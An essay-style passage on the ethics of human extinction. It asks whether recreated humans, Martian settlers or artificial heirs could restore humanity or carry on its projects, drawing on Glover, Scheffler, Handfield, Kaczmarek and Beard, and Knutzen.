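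Qureshi says that some advocates of de-extinction call a species "evolutionarily torpid" rather than extinct while its frozen cells survive. This is reasonable for frozen embryos, which may be living humans in suspended development, but much less so for a genome stored in a crystal. If everyone died tomorrow, it would be strange to say that humanity had survived because the crystal was still in an Austrian salt mine. Qureshi also asks when we could ever declare a species lost on this view. With digital copies, we might never be able to, since somebody could always have kept one.

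Literal resurrection is the most natural description. People talk about languages in this way. UNESCO listed Cornish as extinct until 2010, when it withdrew the label because enthusiasts had learned the language from old texts and some were teaching it to their children. Nobody concluded that Cornish had been alive all through the nineteenth century. (The comparison isn't perfect, because a language may consist of information in a way that a species doesn't.)

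Recreating humans from stored genomes can't undo a terminal extinction, which is permanent by definition. If the Martians' children are *Homo sapiens*, the human population didn't stay at zero, so our extinction was never terminal. The Martians would not have changed the past. Whether an extinction is terminal depends on what happens later, just as whether a couple's quarrel was their last depends on whether they quarrel again. Anyone who called our extinction terminal during the 10,000 years before the children were born would have been making a false prediction.

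If the children are only copies, the human population stays at zero, but the extinction may still not be terminal, because terminal extinction also requires that humanity leave no successors. People who store a genome with instructions for using it have arguably left successors once someone follows the instructions. This would be harder to argue if the Martians had found a frozen body that nobody meant to preserve. If the beings who recreate us are artificial persons whom we made, we had already left successors, so our extinction wasn't terminal even before the first new human was born.

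### What the Martians would restore

Recreating humans would not bring back anyone who had died. A human grown from the genome in the crystal would be something like a much younger twin of the person it came from. Nor would it restore the lives that people would have lived in the meantime. With ten billion people alive at a time, each living for 80 years, there would have been 1.25 trillion lives over 10,000 years. If Martians lived equally good lives on Earth in those years, and would not have lived otherwise, a personist would say that they had already made up for the missing lives. If nobody did, recreating humans afterwards would be too late to make up for them.

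The new people's lives could be very good, which is a reason to create them, but equally a reason to create more Martians. Suppose the existing Martians are worth 100, and they have room for another thousand persons whose lives would be worth 2 in total, whatever their species. If *Homo sapiens* has no value of its own, the future is worth 102 whether they add a thousand Martians or a thousand humans. If the species itself adds 10, the future with humans is worth 112. A personist could choose by tossing a coin, although curiosity about us might be a good reason to choose humans.

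Sandler, in *The Ethics of Reviving Long Extinct Species*, considers separately whether reviving a species would restore lost value and whether it would create new value. If *Homo sapiens* has final value because of what humans are like, then recreating humans restores that value, and this can be done repeatedly. But the strongest case for the species rested on its history, as with Beethoven's piano. If the piano burned, an exact replica would not be the piano he had played. On that view, the dispute about lineage affects value as well as classification, because copies would not share the history, such as walking on the Moon, that children who continue our line would share.

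Cohen's conservatism favours only what already exists, so it gives Martians who find only a crystal storing human genomes no reason to make new humans. Someone could therefore think it terrible to let humanity die out but see no great need to bring it back, just as someone might fight to save a medieval church but not want to rebuild one that burned down 800 years ago.

How the Martians raise the children matters too. In one version, the children learn Spanish and Mandarin from our recordings, read our novels, play our music and know that other human beings made these works. In another, the Martians have our DNA but none of our records, and bring the children up with Martian language and customs. The two groups have the same genes, and we can suppose they are equally happy. If the species has a fixed value, the two groups count equally, but many people would feel that more of humanity had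 returned in the first. Like Frick's disconnected generations, the second group would lack a connection with earlier people, though they would at least have the Martians' past to learn about.

Martian children could also learn from the records. If a Martian school taught its pupils Homer and Bach while humans in the next valley had never heard of either, the Martians would have our culture and the humans would have our genes. Having to choose which group should continue would help people see what they had wanted to survive. Most might not choose the humans, though they might if they imagined the human children's faces.

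Recreated humans might also live much as Colossal's wolves do, on a guarded reserve at a secret location, with no plan to release them. By most definitions, Martians would have brought back *Homo sapiens* even if they kept only a few hundred people behind a fence, fed them well, bred them carefully and studied them. If people mainly feared losing the species, the prospect of such a reserve should greatly relieve them.

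## The last generation's attachment to humankind

A reserve of recreated humans would come too late for anyone who had wanted humanity to carry on. Those who would otherwise be the last humans probably have the most reason to want that. In *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that makes people infertile, but so happy that they don't mind having no children. If everyone took it, they would live out contented lives and humanity would end with them. Glover thought ending the human race would be about the worst thing anyone could do, though he admitted he had no argument to convince people who were indifferent.

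The drug might cheer people up about something they still regard as a loss, or it might stop them caring whether anyone comes after them. In the second case, they would seem to have no attachment left that could give them a reason to continue the species.

Even then, before taking the drug, they have a reason not to. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks how you would react if you knew that you would live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks few people would shrug this off just because they won't be there to see it. It would distress them, but they would care most about the destruction itself, which a pill for the distress wouldn't prevent. Similarly, a father would find no comfort in a pill that made him happily indifferent to his daughter's death.

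Suppose the makers of the drug also offer the last generation heirs. In one version, the heirs are artificial persons who grow up among the last humans, learn their languages and take over their work. In another, they are young Martians who will never learn anything about us and whose parents will settle the empty Earth. Both groups will be as numerous and happy as our descendants would have been. Whether either group satisfies the last generation's reasons for wanting humans to continue depends on what those reasons are about.

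### Handfield's final generations

In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial and belong to the last few generations. Every generation has projects that need later people to continue them, and extinction cuts those projects short. He divides a generation's well-being into private goods, which it produces and enjoys itself, and shared goods, which it gets when later generations carry on what it started.

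In the table, the present generation gets 50 in private goods and another 10 if somebody continues its projects. The next generation is the last in every case. The numbers are invented, and the last two rows extend Handfield's model to non-human heirs.

| Who comes next | Present generation | Next generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | none | 50 |
| Humans with good lives | 60 | 50 | 110 |
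| Humans with wretched lives | 60 | −30 | 30 |
| Artificial heirs who continue the projects | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Martians who know nothing of us | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Some generation has to be the last, so having children only passes the loss of 10 on to them. Lenman had concluded that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no obvious difference when that loss occurs. Handfield replies that people now alive still gain from delaying extinction, while members of the new last generation can't say the delay made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. This gives every generation a reason to delay extinction.

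The third row shows what Handfield considers a tragic conflict. The present generation does better if it has children, but the children's lives are so bad that it would be better overall if they never existed. He thinks such a conflict is almost certain if humanity lasts long enough. In about five billion years the Sun will swell and engulf the Earth, and even if people escape to other stars, the universe will eventually run short of usable energy. The last generations will have strong reasons of their own to keep having children and an impartial reason to stop, and Handfield warns that they may not want to recognize the impartial reason.

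Non-human heirs could postpone this conflict. If artificial persons were comfortable on a planet too cold for human beings, the last humans could leave their work to them instead of having children who would live wretchedly. The universe would still run down eventually, but someone who wanted the work to continue would have no reason to insist on human successors who would suffer.

Handfield says in a footnote that the later generations must continue our culture but don't have to belong to our biological species. He treats the two conditions as the same only because he assumes that no other species will inherit our culture. We would gain nothing if unrelated aliens in a remote part of the universe produced the works we hope our descendants will produce.

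Works that outlast their audience don't seem to help much either. Handfield imagines two versions of a meteorite strike that kills everyone. In one, the paintings in the Uffizi Gallery survive for a while, but somebody gets a hard kick in the shins beforehand. He can't believe that their survival would be worth the kick. That sounds right if nobody will ever see the paintings, but if artificial heirs loved Botticelli, the paintings' survival could be worth much more pain than that.

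### Cancer research, cookery and love of humanity

Scheffler gives the fullest account of why present projects depend on later people. He thinks cancer researchers might lose heart if everyone knew that the Earth would soon be destroyed, because a cure may be a long way off and even an immediate cure would help people only briefly. Much scientific research, political reform and construction is vulnerable in the same way.

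In a second scenario, which Scheffler takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humans become infertile and nobody dies early. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), people in the novel lose interest even in immediate pleasures such as food, sex and art. Glover's drug would prevent this despair, but if Scheffler is right, people's activities would still lose much of their point.

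The philosopher Susan Wolf doubts that so much depends on the future. According to the review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argued that people facing extinction should still find reason to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". That is plausible, but it shows only that some activities would keep their point, and a woman halfway through a fifty-year study of childhood would still have lost the point of her work.

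Artificial heirs could carry on many projects, such as finishing a cathedral or testing a theory of gravity. Cancer research is less straightforward, because they might have no cells in which cancer could grow. But a researcher who wants to end the suffering that cancer causes would hardly want people to keep getting the disease so that the cure would be useful. Other projects depend more directly on human bodies. A cook who has spent her life improving a fish stew wants people to taste it, which heirs without tongues could not do. She has a reason to want there to be creatures with human tastes, though they need not be human and could be Martians with suitable taste buds.

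In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) distinguishes four kinds of reason to care about later people, based on love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. A cancer researcher has a reason of interest, because her work would lose its point if nobody came after her. Reasons of valuation arise because people who value something usually want it to last. A violin maker who values her craft wants somebody to practise it after her death, and an artificial apprentice could do so. Reasons of reciprocity arise because later people need us to leave them a decent world, and we need them if much of what we do is to be worthwhile. All these reasons could also apply to non-human heirs.

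Love of humanity is harder to satisfy in this way. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that our attachment to humanity, more than any contribution we make to it, explains why we should care so much about its future. Someone who has contributed nothing may still want humanity to go on, and won't be satisfied just because somebody can use what others contributed.

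In *Humanity as an Object of Attachment* (2021), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that when we love humanity, we love a species that has sustained a rich set of cultural and personal meanings through its history. Artificial heirs would inherit those meanings without belonging to the species. Wallace also worries that activities might lose their value if human nature changed radically, since our biological limits shape nearly everything we find meaningful. Heirs who never tired or aged might play our music perfectly, but it might not mean to them what it means to us. This worry is about limits, though, and designers could give artificial persons limits like ours.

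Others doubt that people love anything as large as humanity. *Motivating future-oriented actions* (Westerink 2020) discusses a challenge, based on Avner de-Shalit's work, that we care about the survival of our own community. Westerink defends most of Scheffler's view, but argues that later generations can sustain the value of our lives only to the extent that they are like us. By that standard, an artificial person who wrote poems in Welsh might do more to sustain the value of a Welsh poet's life than humans who had forgotten the language.

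Another attachment is the wish for descendants of one's own. The survival of *Homo sapiens* is neither enough to fulfil this wish nor strictly necessary. A grandmother who hopes for great-grandchildren won't be content with artificial heirs, but other people's great-grandchildren wouldn't satisfy her either. She might still have everything she hoped for if her own line slowly became another species.

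Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* discusses how far successors could differ from humanity and still console us, and notes that Scheffler didn't think caregiver robots would suffice. However, a robot could look after people in their old age without being a person or having any interest in what they leave behind. Its failure to console them is therefore weak evidence that heirs who were persons and had that interest would also fail.

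Frick replies to Scheffler that concern of this kind fades with time. Today's cancer researchers may need another century or two of people, but it is hard to see how their work could depend on whether anyone is alive in a million years. Handfield similarly remarks that the end of philosophy soon after his death would threaten his own projects much more than Plato's. Frick wants to explain why humanity should survive far into the future, so he needs a value that doesn't depend on anyone's current projects. For the last generation, though, this fading makes artificial heirs easier to accept. If all the last generation needs is a few centuries of people who understand their work, artificial persons who grew up with them are better placed to provide this than distant human descendants.

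### Debts to the dead

The last generation might also owe something to the people before them. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that causing human extinction would wrong people who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity", even if everyone alive agreed to it. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, and loses ten years of life as a result. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would think Jeff wronged Michael by wasting the gift.

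Finneron-Burns objected in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it would mean to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument needs an unsupported assumption about the benefit of coming into existence. She also denied that people betray the trust of those with whom they could never have made an agreement. If a woman gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's college fees, they don't betray her by spending it on refitting their kitchen.

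Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray her trust, though perhaps with good enough reason. Trust in their sense needs no agreement, because the giver just expects people to do what they ought to. The obligation to the giver is never fully met, because more benefit always makes a sacrifice more worthwhile, but nobody has to sacrifice more than the giver did.

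They also think a good life can be good for someone who would otherwise not have existed. Without that idea, they argue, we couldn't explain why most of us should be grateful to those who prevented nuclear war during the Cold War, since many people now alive would never have been born if it had happened.

Their account leaves little room for a duty to have *human* descendants. Many soldiers who died in the Second World War must have pictured human children growing up in peace. But Kaczmarek and Beard say that wasting a sacrifice is wrong because it disregards the reasons the sacrifice creates, not because it disregards the giver's wishes. If good lives are what make the sacrifice worthwhile, good artificial lives should count too. The last generation could then take Glover's drug, bring up their artificial heirs well and owe the dead nothing more. If those heirs would have better lives than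 human children, the debt to the dead might even be a reason to choose them.

Nonhuman heirs could also take on the debt themselves. If they live in peace because of people who died in a war, and learn from research that ruined a scientist's health, they benefit from those sacrifices as we do. Martians who find the Earth empty and use nothing we made have not benefited, so they owe our dead nothing on this account. Since neither group is human, species membership can't explain the difference in what they owe.

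A critic may object that if givers can decide what their gifts are for, people who sacrificed themselves for human posterity may have a claim that artificial heirs can't satisfy. Suppose a man gives up his savings so that his nephew can keep the family farm, but the nephew sells it and uses the money to feed twice as many people elsewhere. The uncle might reasonably feel let down, even if he agreed that feeding people was the better use. On this objection, though, the duty depends on what each giver wanted, and many were probably thinking of their town, their religion or their own children. Few can have thought about whether posterity would be *Homo sapiens*.

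### Handing on the baton

In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) is sceptical of duties to the past but thinks that extinction would leave important work undone. The main example is science, whose goal is the systematic understanding of nature. Later generations can get closer to that goal, and Knutzen calls the value of doing so "progress-value", as opposed to the "perpetuation-value" of keeping something good going. Scheffler's account is mostly about preserving what people already care about, whereas Knutzen's gives us a reason to want certain kinds of change.

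Unfinished business can come to an end, unlike the wish for more happy lives. If humans completed science and every other project of this kind, Knutzen's argument would give them no reason to continue. Art would not give them one either, because Knutzen doubts that it has a goal in this sense. Handfield adds that later work might detract from earlier achievements. He cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who reports that many people think Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last fights.

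Knutzen compares science to a relay race lasting many lifetimes, in which only one runner crosses the finishing line but the whole team wins. In Knutzen's account, future humans carry the baton, and it doesn't matter which humans they are. If any human can take another's place, it isn't obvious why an artificial person trained by human physicists couldn't. Scientists have never chosen their team by descent, and they already let outsiders join by learning the subject. An artificial physicist who proved a conjecture from her teacher's notebook would surely be finishing the teacher's work.

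Suppose Martians arrive with a complete physics that they worked out for themselves thousands of years ago. Nature is then fully understood, but the human project hasn't succeeded, just as a team doesn't win a relay because runners in another race have finished. A physicist in the last generation might be delighted to read the answer and still be sad that nobody on Earth would ever discover it. She would feel much the same if the answer came from an isolated community of humans on a distant planet, because she is disappointed that it didn't grow out of her own colleagues' work.

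### Like a family or like a race

Some members of the last generation may still want human beings to continue, even if they accept that artificial heirs would keep their culture and finish their work. They may feel that something will be missing when no humans are left. Grau acknowledges that a preference based on a biological fact can look much like racism or sexism at first glance, but he supports Williams's defence of loyalty to the species. Williams preferred to call this attitude "humanism" and denied that it was a prejudice.

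Partiality to family usually rests on a relationship. Parents feed their daughter, worry about her and share years of memories with her, whether or not she is adopted. The last generation has no such relationship with humans who will never exist, but it could have one with artificial children it had brought up. If a couple raised an artificial son but left everything to a human stranger because their son was "not one of us", their behaviour would resemble the worst kind of family feeling.

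Partiality to a race looks suspect even when it harms nobody. Most people would be uneasy about a man whose dearest wish was for white people to exist in the year 3000, although few would object to a woman who hoped that people would still speak Welsh. Race is a poor thing to value for its own sake, because skin colour brings no way of life with it. But human bodies give us long childhoods, laughter and a particular kind of old age, and partiality to our species is easier to excuse in someone who loves these things.

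This excuse still doesn't cover attachment to the species itself. If she learned that the next generation would have exactly these bodies and childhoods but couldn't interbreed with us, she should be satisfied. If she wasn't, and her only reason was that they weren't *Homo sapiens*, her wish would be hard to tell apart from his. Many real attachments are mixed, as when people hope a small nation will survive because they care about its ancestry as well as its songs. It would be harsh to call all of these people racist, and the same goes for someone who simply wants there to be humans.

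The last generation may act on this wish by declining the drug and having human children because it prefers them, since nobody has a right to be created instead. But once artificial heirs exist, they are persons with their own interests, and loyalty to a species, which McMahan ranks among the weaker ties, couldn't justify neglecting them. So the attachment seems permissible in roughly the way a taste for one's own landscape is. People may use it to choose between otherwise acceptable options, but those who lack it aren't failing in a duty.

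### When nobody human is left

When the last human dies, nobody will be left who could favor future humans as their own kind, so nobody will have that reason to continue the species. The artificial heirs may have loved particular humans, but that love doesn't commit them to creating more.

Scheffler points out that people value wills because wills seem to extend our agency beyond death and help to sustain what we care about. Suppose the last generation leaves its heirs a store of human embryos, and the heirs promise to bring up human children once the climate has recovered. The promise gives them a reason to do so, and a serious one if the last generation had cared deeply about it. But promises can oblige people to do many things that have no great value in themselves, such as keeping an old man's clocks wound after his death.

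Martians who found the embryos and the instructions would have promised nothing, but they might still grant the request out of respect or curiosity. Wallace considers whether humanity in his richer sense has a value that doesn't depend on our attachment to it. If it does, Martians could have an impartial reason to continue us, which they would have to weigh against whatever else they could do with the land.

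In the version of Glover's case where the drug removes all concern for the future, the last people would die content and might not ask anything of their heirs. Their heirs would then have only the wishes of earlier generations to go by.
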